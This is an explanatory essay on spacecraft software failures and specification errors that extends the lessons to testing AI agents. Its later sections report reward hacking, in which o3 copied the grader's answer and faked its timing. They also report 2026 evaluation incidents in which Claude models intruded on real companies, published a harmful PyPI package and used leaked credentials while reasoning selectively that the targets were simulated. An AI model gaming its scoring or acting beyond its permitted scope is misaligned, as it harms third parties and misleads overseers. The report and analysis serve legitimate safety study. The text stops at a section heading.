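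Ariane 5 carried two such units, but they ran the same software and measured the same flight. The backup overflowed first and shut down. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same, and the main computer had no backup to switch to. This was a common-cause failure like DART's, although both of Ariane's units were in working order.

The active unit then sent the main computer diagnostic data about its own failure. The computer read these data as the rocket's attitude, calculated a large deviation that had not happened, and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct it. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore off the boosters. The self-destruct system then destroyed the rocket, as designed.

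The board wrote that the unit's supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The specification's exception rule was wrong for a design error that both units shared, its alignment rule was wrong for Ariane 5, and it did not include the trajectory.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and requiring sensors to always send their best estimate. The second recommendation needs care, since Schiaparelli crashed because its software kept relying on a bad estimate.

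### Pounds and newtons

The unit error that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 was in ground software. The spacecraft's own software used the right units.

The orbiter steadied itself with reaction wheels and regularly fired small thrusters to slow the wheels down. Each firing also changed the orbiter's path slightly, so navigators on Earth needed to know how strong the firing had been. Ground software calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software produced pound-seconds, a unit 4.45 times as large.

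Take a firing with an impulse of 10 newton-seconds. The file would have contained

$$\frac{10}{4.45} \approx 2.25$$

and the navigation software would have read this as 2.25 newton-seconds. For a spacecraft of 629 kg, the orbiter's mass at launch, the real change in velocity would be about 16 mm/s and the recorded one under 4 mm/s.

One such error hardly matters, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The orbiter had solar panels on one side only, so sunlight kept turning it. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel this effect, then dropped the plan without telling the navigation team.

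| Closest approach to Mars | Altitude |
|---|---|
| Planned | 226 km |
| Estimated during the last week | 150–170 km |
| Estimated about an hour before the engine burn | As low as 110 km |
| Lowest considered survivable | 80 km |
| Calculated after the loss | 57 km |

The navigators had noticed in April, within a week of starting to use the files, that the thruster data looked wrong. But they could measure velocity directly only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The orbiter was also sending back its own calculations of the velocity changes, in metric units, but the navigation team did not learn of these data until long after launch. NASA's board thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake.

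According to the board, the code departed from a correct specification. The developers later explained that they had reused software from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, in which the conversion factor was inside an equation and not clearly commented. The new spacecraft had different thrusters, so they replaced that equation with one the manufacturer had supplied in English units, which removed the factor. They tested the result against a hand calculation that contained the same error.

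### Starliner's clock

On its first uncrewed flight, on 20 December 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule took its mission time from the Atlas V rocket that carried it. It read the rocket's clock hours before launch, but should have read it during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets that clock for lift-off.

Starliner was due to fire its engines about half an hour after lift-off to reach a stable orbit. Its clock showed that the time for this burn had passed hours earlier, so the capsule skipped it. Controllers sent the command after some trouble with the radio link, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the International Space Station. It landed safely two days after launch.

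The software could have caught the error with a simple consistency check, because a capsule that has just separated from its rocket cannot be many hours into its flight. But Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said the team had not recognised how much depended on the clock, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*.

Because of the missed burn, engineers reviewed the rest of the software and found a second fault while the capsule was still in orbit. Before re-entry, Starliner sheds its service module, which then fires its own thrusters to move clear. The module needed one table of thruster settings while attached to the capsule and another afterwards, but the software contained only the first. The module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield. Boeing sent up a correction in time. The controller with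 the missing table was based on a design from another programme, so reuse contributed to this fault too.

NASA described both faults as coding errors and classed the flight as a "high visibility close call". Its public summary does not quote the requirement for reading the clock, so it is unclear whether the programmers departed from that requirement or followed one that omitted the terminal count.

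### Lunar Trailblazer's solar panels

NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, a small satellite meant to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025 and stopped communicating the next day. The explanation became public a year later, when NPR obtained the review board's findings through a Freedom of Information Act request (Gizmodo: *The Stupidest Glitch Imaginable Killed a $72 Million Lunar Mission*). *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (Palca, 2026) reported that the software had pointed the solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun.

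The cause was a minus sign. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) traces it to the definition of the axis around which each panel turned. The interface document said that a positive angle meant a clockwise turn, and the motors behaved accordingly in ground tests. The engineers who prepared the commands had defined the axis as pointing away from the spacecraft instead of into it, which reverses the direction. A panel that should turn through an angle $\theta$ then turns through $-\theta$, and misses its target by

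$$\theta - (-\theta) = 2\theta$$

A command to turn 90 degrees would therefore leave the panel facing exactly the wrong way. This error was hard-coded into the safe mode.

The satellite might have survived the minus sign alone. But its software also had a voltage limit set too low, so it flagged acceptable voltages as excessive. A power specialist had worked out the correct limit during development, but it never reached the final fault-protection documents, and the software followed the outdated limit in them.

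Because of another bug, the response to these false alarms left the safe-mode commands running when it should have stopped them, so two sets of commands conflicted and the computer restarted. Lockheed Martin, which built the satellite, had not examined how its command sequences would interact if they ran at the same time.

Controllers corrected the panels' direction in flight but did not save the correction in permanent memory, so the next reset restored the wrong angle. Resets also left the radio misconfigured, and for four hours the team could see the satellite's signal but could not send the repairs it had prepared. The radio came up correctly on its third restart, but the battery ran out within five minutes. The NASA board concluded that the team could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time.

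### Leveson's argument

These accidents suggest that software can be reliable and still unsafe. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, studied five accidents, including those of Ariane 5, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander. She argued that most software-related accidents happen when the software "reliably performs the wrong function".

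In this argument, reliability is how consistently a program does what its designers intended, while safety depends on how that behaviour affects the whole system. The alignment software caused no harm on Ariane 4 but led to the loss of an Ariane 5, although the software's design had hardly changed. A good record on one vehicle is therefore no evidence of safety on another until someone has checked that the conditions are the same. Leveson accepted that changing working software often introduces errors, but concluded that engineers should analyse reused software again for its new setting, and rewrite it if the analysis would cost too much.

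Some standard protections therefore don't work against a wrong specification. A second copy of a program guards against a broken computer but repeats any mistake in the design. Leveson and John Knight found in experiments that even separate teams writing their own versions from one specification tend to make errors on the same difficult inputs.

Leveson also cited a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. This is better evidence than a handful of famous accidents, though it covers only two projects.

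Leveson pushed the argument too far in the case of Mars Climate Orbiter. She wrote that the requirements were incorrect in every accident she studied, except perhaps the loss of a Milstar satellite through a mistyped constant. But NASA's board had found that the orbiter's specification was correct and that the programmers had not followed it. Leveson reported a rival claim that JPL had never specified the units, but the developers, whom she also quoted, agreed with the board that the specification required metric units.

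### Can any failure be a "wrong requirement"?

After an accident, one can always write a requirement that would have prevented it. Ariane 5 should have tolerated large values of horizontal bias, and Starliner should have ignored the rocket's clock until the terminal count. Because this is true of every failure, pointing to a missing requirement is not enough to explain why a particular one happened.

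Johnson and Holloway made this objection in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*. They saw hindsight bias in much of the research: investigators assume that someone must have missed a requirement, because engineers would have fixed the problem had they known about it. The share of problems attributed to requirements also varies widely between studies. It was 40% in a review of industrial control system incidents, 24% in a study of more than 1,000 bug reports, and 8% in an earlier study of over 16,000. Johnson and Holloway thought that the last two differed mainly because one used nine broad categories and the other several dozen narrow ones.

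Their main example is a Boeing 717 whose right engine shut down in flight in 2002. Both channels of the engine's electronic controller had failed. One had a memory fault, which an investigator could describe as a bad requirement for how to fill unused memory. The other had cracked solder joints. Both channels used the same type of resistor, whose joints cracked as they heated and cooled, so rewriting the memory requirement would have left that weakness in place. About three weeks later, the same aircraft lost power in its left engine, apparently for similar reasons.

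The objection is a good reason to be strict about evidence, but it does not refute Leveson's argument. An investigator can check what was written in the documents before the accident and whether the project already had information that contradicted them.

| Loss or failure | What the specification said beforehand | What the software did | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, shutdown | Stop the processor after any exception | Stopped it | Wrong specification |
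| Ariane 5, overflow | Nothing about the new trajectory | Failed on that trajectory | Silent specification |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Report impulse in newton-seconds | Reported pound-seconds | Code departed from specification |
| Starliner's clock | Not quoted in NASA's summary | Read the time hours early | Coding error, according to NASA |
| Lunar Trailblazer's panels | Positive angles are clockwise | Treated them as anticlockwise | Commands departed from specification |

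Ariane 5 easily passes this test. The software followed a written shutdown rule, and the project had the trajectory data but chose to leave them out of the specification. Mars Climate Orbiter fails the same test, which shows that the diagnosis can come out either way and isn't just hindsight.

### Instructions that are never complete

People rarely give an AI agent instructions as detailed as a flight specification. A user might ask it to "clean up the old files in this folder" without saying what counts as old, or whether to keep the only copy of a contract. Engineers writing flight software have to settle such questions before launch, while an agent settles them as it works by inferring what the user probably meant.

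Nobody could list every exception in advance, so instructions normally have gaps, and agents are useful in large part because they can fill them. Unclear scope, for example, was a problem in several tasks given to Anthropic's Claude in 2026, where the model had to infer which systems it was allowed to touch.

Training also shapes agents through a specification that their users never see. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score stands in for what they want, much as speed stood in for Mach number when Curiosity opened its parachute. If a coding task is scored by whether a set of tests passes, a program that fixes the bug gets full marks, and so does one that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for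 solutions like the second, which meet the stated objective without achieving the intended result.

For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, gave models automatically scored programming and research tasks and looked for attempts that exploited the scoring. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a faster program. Its solution found the correct answer the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared fast.

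METR found reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 attempts (30.4%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks. The rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the models could see the scoring code, but the two sets differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison. o3 is also an old model now, and its rates may not apply to current models.

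When asked, the models could also recognise that users did not want this. A clearer description of the goal might therefore not have helped much. On Ariane 5, by contrast, nobody had understood what the specification would lead to.

Ariane 5 encountered the flaw in its software's specification during flight, without the software searching for it, whereas an AI agent may find such flaws by trying many approaches to a task. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, so a capable agent may regularly exploit a loophole that a fixed program would never reach. For the same reason, a scoring rule that worked well for a weaker model may be unsafe for a stronger one, just as Ariane 4's software was unsafe on the faster Ariane 5.

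### When an agent corrects its instructions

An AI agent can also use common sense to correct a bad instruction. If a good language model had prepared Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster files, it would have had a specification that required newton-seconds and a manufacturer's equation that gave pound-seconds. It would probably have noticed the conflict and converted the numbers, which the real software could not do.

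But if an engineer had noticed the same problem and added the conversion to the navigation software, the numbers would have been converted twice, making every firing look 4.45 times too strong instead of 4.45 times too weak. If the agent had converted only some files, the error would have varied from day to day and been much harder to recognise. The real software made the same mistake every time, and investigators identified the factor of 4.45 six days after the loss.

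An agent can also "correct" an instruction that was right. An agent asked to tidy up Ariane 4's software might have removed the alignment feature, since it did nothing useful on almost every flight. The agent could not have known about the 1989 countdown unless someone had written down what the feature was for.

One precaution is to have the agent report a suspected mistake in an instruction before acting on its own correction, so that people can fix the instruction for everyone who uses it.

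Another safeguard is to record the reason for each important instruction, as Leveson recommended for spacecraft requirements. An agent told to keep a set of log files "because the auditors need them until June" can better decide what to do with copies, or what to do in July. The reasons also have to be kept up to date. By 1996, the reason for running Ariane's alignment function after lift-off no longer applied, but the software still ran it.

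## What makes a situation an edge case, and why tests miss it

Ariane 5's trajectory lay outside the specification of its inertial reference system, although any Ariane 5 would have flown one like it. Engineers often call this kind of situation an edge case, a term that can mean at least four things:

- Rare: the situation seldom occurs.
- Extreme: some quantity is at or beyond the end of its expected range.
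- Untested: the situation can occur in use, but no test or simulation included it.
- Unforeseeable: nobody could reasonably have known about it beforehand.

Edge cases can be rare, extreme, untested or unforeseeable, and each kind needs a different remedy. Testers can catch a rare event by running more tests, and engineers can prepare for an extreme one by adding margin. An untested situation needs a new test rather than more runs of the old ones. If a situation is unforeseeable, the system needs a fallback that works whatever the cause.

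A 1999 launch failure shows how easily people can confuse these meanings. Paul Cheng and Patrick Smith of the Aerospace Corporation reported in 2007 that the upper stages of a rocket carrying a military satellite did not separate because technicians had wrapped thermal tape too tightly around a connector. The technicians had been instructed to apply the tape "within 0.5 inches" of a flange, with no minimum distance. Engineers then checked telemetry from earlier flights and found that the connector had jammed every time, so only its failure to pull free was rare. Seven of those flights had avoided failure only because the jammed connectors jerked apart at the end of their travel.

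For investigating a loss, it is most useful to define an edge case as a situation that a system can encounter in use but that its designers did not specify, model or test. Investigators can check a project's documents to see whether a situation fits this definition. To measure rarity they would need many flights, and to call something unforeseeable they have to judge what other people should have known. The definition is broad, because no test programme covers everything. Every flight involves some untested situations, and most do no harm. Calling a situation an edge case therefore helps explain why nobody saw the failure coming, but not why the software failed.

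### Three losses and four meanings

The conditions that led to the losses of Mars Polar Lander, Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R were all edge cases in the sense that they were untested, but the other three meanings of the term fit them poorly.

| | False signal from the legs | Saturated IMU | Crater rim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare? | No, most leg tests produced a long enough signal | No, according to ESA's board | No, it was a fixed feature of the route |
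| Extreme? | No | Yes for the IMU, no for the parachute | A large change in height |
| Untested? | Yes, with the touchdown software | Yes | Simulations covered the terrain poorly |
| Unforeseeable? | No, a 1997 test recorded it | No, according to ESA's board | Probably not |

Schiaparelli came closest to meeting an extreme condition, since it rotated faster than its IMU could measure, but the circumstances that produced the rotation were normal. According to Tolker-Nielsen, the parachute opened at about Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07. The lander was also fairly steady at that moment, with its axis about 6.5 degrees from the airflow and a sideways rotation of less than 3 degrees per second. When NASA and JPL engineers simulated the deployment with their own, more detailed parachute model, the rotation exceeded the IMU's limit in a significant number of runs. ESA's board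 concluded that rates high enough to saturate the IMU "were to be expected".

It is less clear what Hakuto-R's engineers knew. They would have known that the crater had a rim, but ispace did not say in its statement whether anyone had compared the rim's height with the software's rejection threshold before the flight.

### The argument that these were ordinary conditions

These cases suggest that the three landers met ordinary conditions that their teams had not tested. The argument has four premises:

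1. Each condition was part of the planned flight. Mars Polar Lander had to unfold its legs, Schiaparelli had to open its parachute, and Hakuto-R's route crossed the rim.
2. The teams had not adequately tested how the flight software would respond to that condition.
3. Nothing broke. The sensors behaved as sensors of their kind do, and the software did what its programmers had written.
4. A test that included the condition would probably have exposed the failure.

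If all four are true, the teams could have prevented the losses by choosing different tests, without predicting anything exotic.

The first two premises are well supported, but the third is less certain for Mars Polar Lander because no flight data confirm how it was lost. Casani listed six other causes that the board considered plausible, including a micrometeoroid strike on the heat shield and a collision with the lander's parachute.

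The fourth premise is the weakest because it concerns tests that nobody ran. JPL's board wrote only that repeating the leg deployment with correct wiring "might have detected" the error. On Schiaparelli, engineers could not run the obvious test because their test bench could not feed simulated motion to the IMU. They used the bench only to check the IMU's electrical connections and the direction of its axes. They could have simulated a saturated IMU in software, but to find the fault they also needed the right flag duration. With the assumed duration of 15 milliseconds, the attitude error would have been under 3 degrees and the landing software would probably have passed.

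### Hindsight and recorded warnings

Johnson and Holloway's objection about hindsight applies to this argument too, because investigators know after a crash which condition to examine, but the engineers had thousands to consider. In 2007, for example, computers on F-22 fighters failed when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment. Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, doubted that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line in advance, and suggested that a realistic test flight was a better way to find the error.

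The Aerospace Corporation's database lists more than 20,000 anomalies from the manufacture, launch and operation of rockets and satellites. An investigator could find a precedent for almost any failure in a record that large, so finding one doesn't settle whether the failure was an edge case.

Some warnings were specific, and people on the project had them before the loss. The strongest example is from Mars Polar Lander, where a leg test produced a false signal two weeks before the code review. JPL's board thought the sensor engineer, who was absent from the review, would probably have known about the signal and could have told the programmers, so acting on this warning would have taken one conversation.

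Schiaparelli's warning was less direct. Before the flight, the project's simulations had produced a rotation rate above 150 degrees per second. This was below the IMU's limit of about 187.5, so it did not predict saturation, but it left a margin of less than 40 degrees per second for anything the simulations omitted. Nobody investigated what could push the rate higher. ESA's board cited a NASA paper published in 2013, three years before Schiaparelli's launch, as evidence that supersonic parachutes behave more violently than the project assumed.

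For Hakuto-R, ispace has disclosed no such warning, and nobody is known to have raised a concern about the rim. Repeating the simulations with the new terrain after the late change of landing site would still have been good general practice.

The reply therefore succeeds for Mars Polar Lander, partly succeeds for Schiaparelli, and is weak for Hakuto-R. Even for Mars Polar Lander, the public record does not show how many equally clear warnings turned out to be harmless. Investigating 500 oddities for a week each would take one engineer about ten years. Whether a team should have followed up a warning depends on that workload as well as on the warning's content.

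### Prokop's study of 55 incidents

A larger set of cases can show whether these three are typical. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (2024) covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every case they could document in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused a loss, a delay or a serious close call. They included a case only if different software might have changed the outcome.

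Of the 55 incidents in the set, 31 involved spacecraft, 8 launch vehicles, 8 aviation and 2 missiles. The other six were three involving medical devices, a regional power cut, and outages at Amazon and Facebook. Eight incidents killed or injured people, and 19 ended in the complete loss of the vehicle or mission.

For each incident, the teams asked whether the software produced wrong output or none, whether a reboot would have cleared the problem, and whether extra code could have prevented it. They asked whether the error began in the program's logic, its stored data, a sensor reading or a command. They also judged whether the cause was an "unknown-unknown", meaning one the project could not have discovered with reasonable effort.

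Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, had reported results for an earlier set of 47 incidents:

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 47 | 55 |
| Wrong output | 87% | 85% |
| No output | 13% | 15% |
| Error in code or logic | 62% | 58% |
| Error in stored data | 13% | 16% |
| Error from sensor or command input | 25% | 26% |
| Extra code could have prevented it | 30% | 40% |
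| Unknown-unknown | 20% | 16% |

Wrong output is harder to detect than no output. If a computer stops responding, a watchdog timer (a clock that the computer has to keep resetting) can detect the failure. But Hakuto-R's computer kept producing altitude figures on time until the end, so a watchdog timer would not have detected that the figures were wrong.

The figure for absent code is the most relevant to edge cases. In 22 of the 55 incidents, the teams judged that extra code could have prevented the failure. They classed nine of those as unknown-unknowns, but thought the project could reasonably have known about the problem in the other 13, which include Mars Polar Lander and Hakuto-R. Schiaparelli is not in the set.

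This supports the view that many untested conditions are foreseeable, but hindsight may have influenced the result, since the teams knew how every incident had ended. Prokop called several of the categories subjective, and the changes between versions support this. The number of incidents with absent code rose from about 14 to 22 while the set grew by eight. Unless every added incident fell into that category, the teams must have reclassified or replaced some of the older ones. Prokop's slides from March 2024 also give the share of incidents with absent code as 40% in one place and 36% in another.

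The study also leaves out flights on which similar software worked, so nobody can use it to calculate how likely a spacecraft is to fail. Its 85% figure for wrong output applies only to failures that became notable incidents.

NASA (2026) later reviewed software hazards across its programmes and also found that different programmes shared the same failure modes, but it did not update Prokop's figures.

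### Why rebooting seldom helps

Prokop's teams judged that a reboot would have worked in only 4 of the 55 incidents. Three were among the eight in which the software produced no output, and one was among the 47 in which the output was wrong. That one involved a Patriot missile battery in 1991, whose rounding error grew the longer its clock ran, so a restart would have helped by resetting the clock. In most other cases, the computer would have restarted with the same faulty code or settings.

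A computer restart can also cause the loss of a spacecraft. The Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon in 2019 after restarts shut down its engine during the descent.

These figures probably make rebooting look worse than it is, because a freeze that a restart fixes within seconds may never count as a notable incident. Other safeguards that work are undercounted for the same reason. Prokop's 55 incidents include Clementine, a lunar spacecraft launched in 1994. Its computer froze just after commanding a thruster to fire, and the watchdog program that should have limited the firing froze too, so the fuel ran out. Engineers on a later mission, NEAR, built the watchdog into the hardware. NEAR's computer also crashed, and its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the watchdog cut off each firing at once. NEAR survived and is not among the 55 incidents.

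The numbers also depend on a few debatable decisions. The paper counts the 2003 power cut in North America and the 2021 Facebook outage as fixable by a reboot, but the slides count both as not fixable. This difference alone changes the success rate for silent failures from three in eight to one in eight.

### How a test can miss code that isn't there

Engineers usually test software against its requirements. If no requirement covers a condition, there is often no code to handle it and no test to show that the code is missing.

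Mars Polar Lander had a second software error that illustrates this. The lander carried a backup radio receiver, and the software was meant to switch to it if no command arrived for a set time. After landing, however, the software would start timing only once it had received a command. If the main receiver had failed during the descent, no command could have arrived, so the software would never have started timing or switched to the backup.

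Several tests had covered the change from descent to surface operations. In each one, the simulated lander touched down successfully, and the testers then set up the receiver fault by sending it commands, which a lander with a broken receiver could not have received. The software reviews were well attended but also missed the error. Engineers found it only after the loss, when they listed the ways the lander could have gone silent and looked for the code that should have handled each one.

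The error probably did not cause the loss, because the receiver is unlikely to have failed during the descent, and a later command sequence could have switched receivers in some circumstances. But the method that found the error would have worked as well before launch. JPL's board recommended that engineers plan tests by starting from possible failures, and that testers assume the software contains an error and look for the conditions that would break it.

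### Why more simulated runs may not help

Engineers cannot rehearse a Mars landing, so they simulate it thousands of times. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer chooses each run's wind, air density and other inputs at random from the ranges engineers expect. Engineers then use the share of runs that fail to estimate the chance of failure.

If no run fails, the chance of failure could still be more than zero. Suppose each run has a chance $p$ of failing and the runs are independent. The chance that all $n$ runs succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

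$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For small $p$, this gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 1,000 runs without a failure suggest that the failure rate in the simulation is below about 0.3%. That rate applies to Mars only if the simulation matches Mars closely enough.

Schiaparelli's simulation missed the IMU saturation because its parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy. In an invented example, simulated peak rotation rates without pulsing average 90 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 15. The IMU's limit of 187.5 degrees per second is then 6.5 standard deviations above the average, so even 10,000 runs would almost certainly stay below it. If pulsing adds 90 degrees per second in reality, the true average is 180, and about 31% of real descents would saturate the IMU.

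| Simulated runs, none saturated | 95% upper bound | True rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 31% |

If a simulation contains a modeling error, running it more times makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. ESA's board warned that "one mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything".

A second test facility does not help if it leaves out the same conditions as the first. Schiaparelli's test bench, which combined flight-like electronics with a simulated landing, also left out the disturbances that occur as a parachute inflates. The project had also planned a high-altitude parachute drop, but cancelled it. The board concluded that even this test would have missed the problem, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound. The violent forces grow rapidly above Mach 1.4 and become severe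 at about Mach 2.

### Worst-case analysis

ESA's board recommended using both Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates how often something will go wrong, and worst-case analysis, which tests whether it can go wrong at all in the conditions the vehicle might meet. For the worst-case analysis, engineers would change one input at a time by a fixed amount and record how much the rotation rate changed. They would then work out the worst value each important input could reach in flight and calculate the effect of those values occurring together.

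For Schiaparelli, one important input was the angle between the lander's axis and the line up to its parachute. The board thought this angle had likely exceeded 8 or 9 degrees, enough to saturate the IMU. An engineer could have used the IMU's limit to calculate what angle would saturate it, then asked a parachute specialist whether that angle was possible. The engineer would not have needed to know how often the angle occurs, which the project's model got wrong.

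The method ignores probability, so engineers may add weight and cost to protect against a combination that will never happen. Like a Monte Carlo simulation, it can also miss an input that nobody has thought of, so the board recommended a separate search for missing inputs.

Engineers can also start from the consequence and leave the cause open. They don't need a parachute model to ask what the software would do if the IMU stayed saturated for a whole second. Nobody on the project treated saturation as a danger to analyse, because the simulations had not produced it.

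### What this means for testing AI agents

An AI agent can respond differently each time it receives the same task, so developers have to run a test more than once. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

Repeating a task measures this kind of variation well, but it provides little information about other tasks or about the same task in changed surroundings. Three hundred perfect runs of one task put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for that task under those conditions. Testing three hundred different tasks, chosen to match what users ask for, would support a much broader claim.

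Researchers can measure the effect of changed conditions by altering them deliberately, as Kaynar and colleagues did in the 2026 experiments where partial data led to confident wrong answers in 38.3% of runs. Suppose a developer tests a similar agent 300 times with complete data and finds no such errors. The upper bound is again 1%. If 5% of the tables that the agent meets in use are incomplete, and it handles them as badly as the agents in the experiments did, the real error rate will be about

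$$0.05 \times 0.383 \approx 1.9\%$$

This is almost twice the bound, and another 3,000 tests with complete data would lower the bound further. The experiments also had a limited range, with only 30 tasks.

Conditions can also change over time. The agents that Ren and Zhang studied relied on old notes and acted on the wrong targets after their surroundings had changed between sessions. A test in which nothing changed could not have revealed this danger.

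A full worst-case analysis of an agent is impractical because nobody can list every message, file and web page it might read. But an agent's tools and permissions are limited, so developers can list its most dangerous actions. For a coding agent that can delete a database, they could ask which false beliefs would make the deletion seem reasonable, such as that the database is empty or only a test copy. They could then build tests that encourage each belief, using an empty query result, a misleading name or an outdated note, and see whether the agent checks before it deletes anything.

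This method still depends on someone thinking of the false belief. Anthropic's pre-release tests had this kind of gap before the 2026 incidents involving its Claude models.

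## AI agents that misread their situation: the Claude incidents of 2026

Four Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations while attempting capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Before these incidents came to light, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was simulated and had no intended solution within its limits. The misconfiguration accidentally created something close to those conditions.

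An outside company, Irregular, had built the challenges. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released versions, which is normal when developers measure what a model can do.

Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed one of its own in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. CNN and The Indian Express later reported that Meta and Google had confirmed intrusions by their models during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth among transcripts that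 the first search had missed.

| Model | What it wrote about its situation | Evidence against this | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The machines belong to the exercise | Signs that they were unrelated machines | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company is real but part of the exercise | Nobody had given permission | In the run studied most closely, it lost access |
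| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Genuine websites, certificates and security scanners | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The internet is a sealed replica | Genuine certificates, then a real company's name | It recognised the company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it withdrew that view in September. In its later assessment, Anthropic identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which it defines as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

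A simple calculation separates the two. Let $B$ be the value of finishing the task, $H$ the harm if the target is real, and $p$ the chance that it is real. Continuing makes sense only if

$$B > pH$$

Biased reasoning makes the model underestimate $p$. A reckless model continues even when its own estimate of $p$ is high enough that it should stop.

### Mythos 5 and the "simulated" internet

Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. Early in the run it found a way onto the real internet, and it soon decided to reach its target by publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. It spent most of the session trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number.

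Shortly after settling on this plan, Mythos 5 wrote that the site's protection against bots looked like the real internet, and that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay". Then it concluded again that it was in a simulation. It took two genuine details as proof of staging: the security certificates, which came from authorities it did not recognise, and the date on the computers, which was in 2026.

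The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 described them as scripted actors in the exercise and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter that company's live database. It was preparing another package when the session timed out.

A model whose prompt rules out internet access has some reason to doubt an apparent internet, especially since designers of these exercises add realistic details. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should overcome that doubt:

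$$\frac{P(\text{sim} \mid E)}{P(\text{real} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{sim})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{sim})}{P(E \mid \text{real})}$$

Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, the odds are

$$\frac{99}{2^7} \approx 0.77$$

and the real internet is the better guess. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven signs. But they were not independent, because a replica good enough to copy one feature of the internet would probably copy others too. Counting signs therefore can't settle whether its conclusion was unreasonable.

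One of Anthropic's main measurements has a related weakness. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the earlier context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes this gap to bias. But the copies presumably had not seen the prompt's claim about internet access, and a strong but honest prior belief would produce part of the gap.

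The resampling experiments are harder to explain that way. Researchers edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the system was real, and reran the model from that point. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as without the added signs.

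This changed only when a tool result contained an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. In those runs, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Mythos 5's answers to questions were also inconsistent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researcher asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%, though it had learned nothing new about the target. By the rule above, a 5% chance justifies continuing only if the possible harm is less than 20 times the value of the task. At 1%, that limit rises to 100 times the value. When Mythos 5 admitted some risk and researchers challenged it this way, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its actions 7% of the time.

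The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told its answer was a private note (27%, against 13%). Tools that read a model's internal activity gave hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

Mythos 5's recent actions strongly affected whether it stopped. When researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum" also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

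### The research model that stopped

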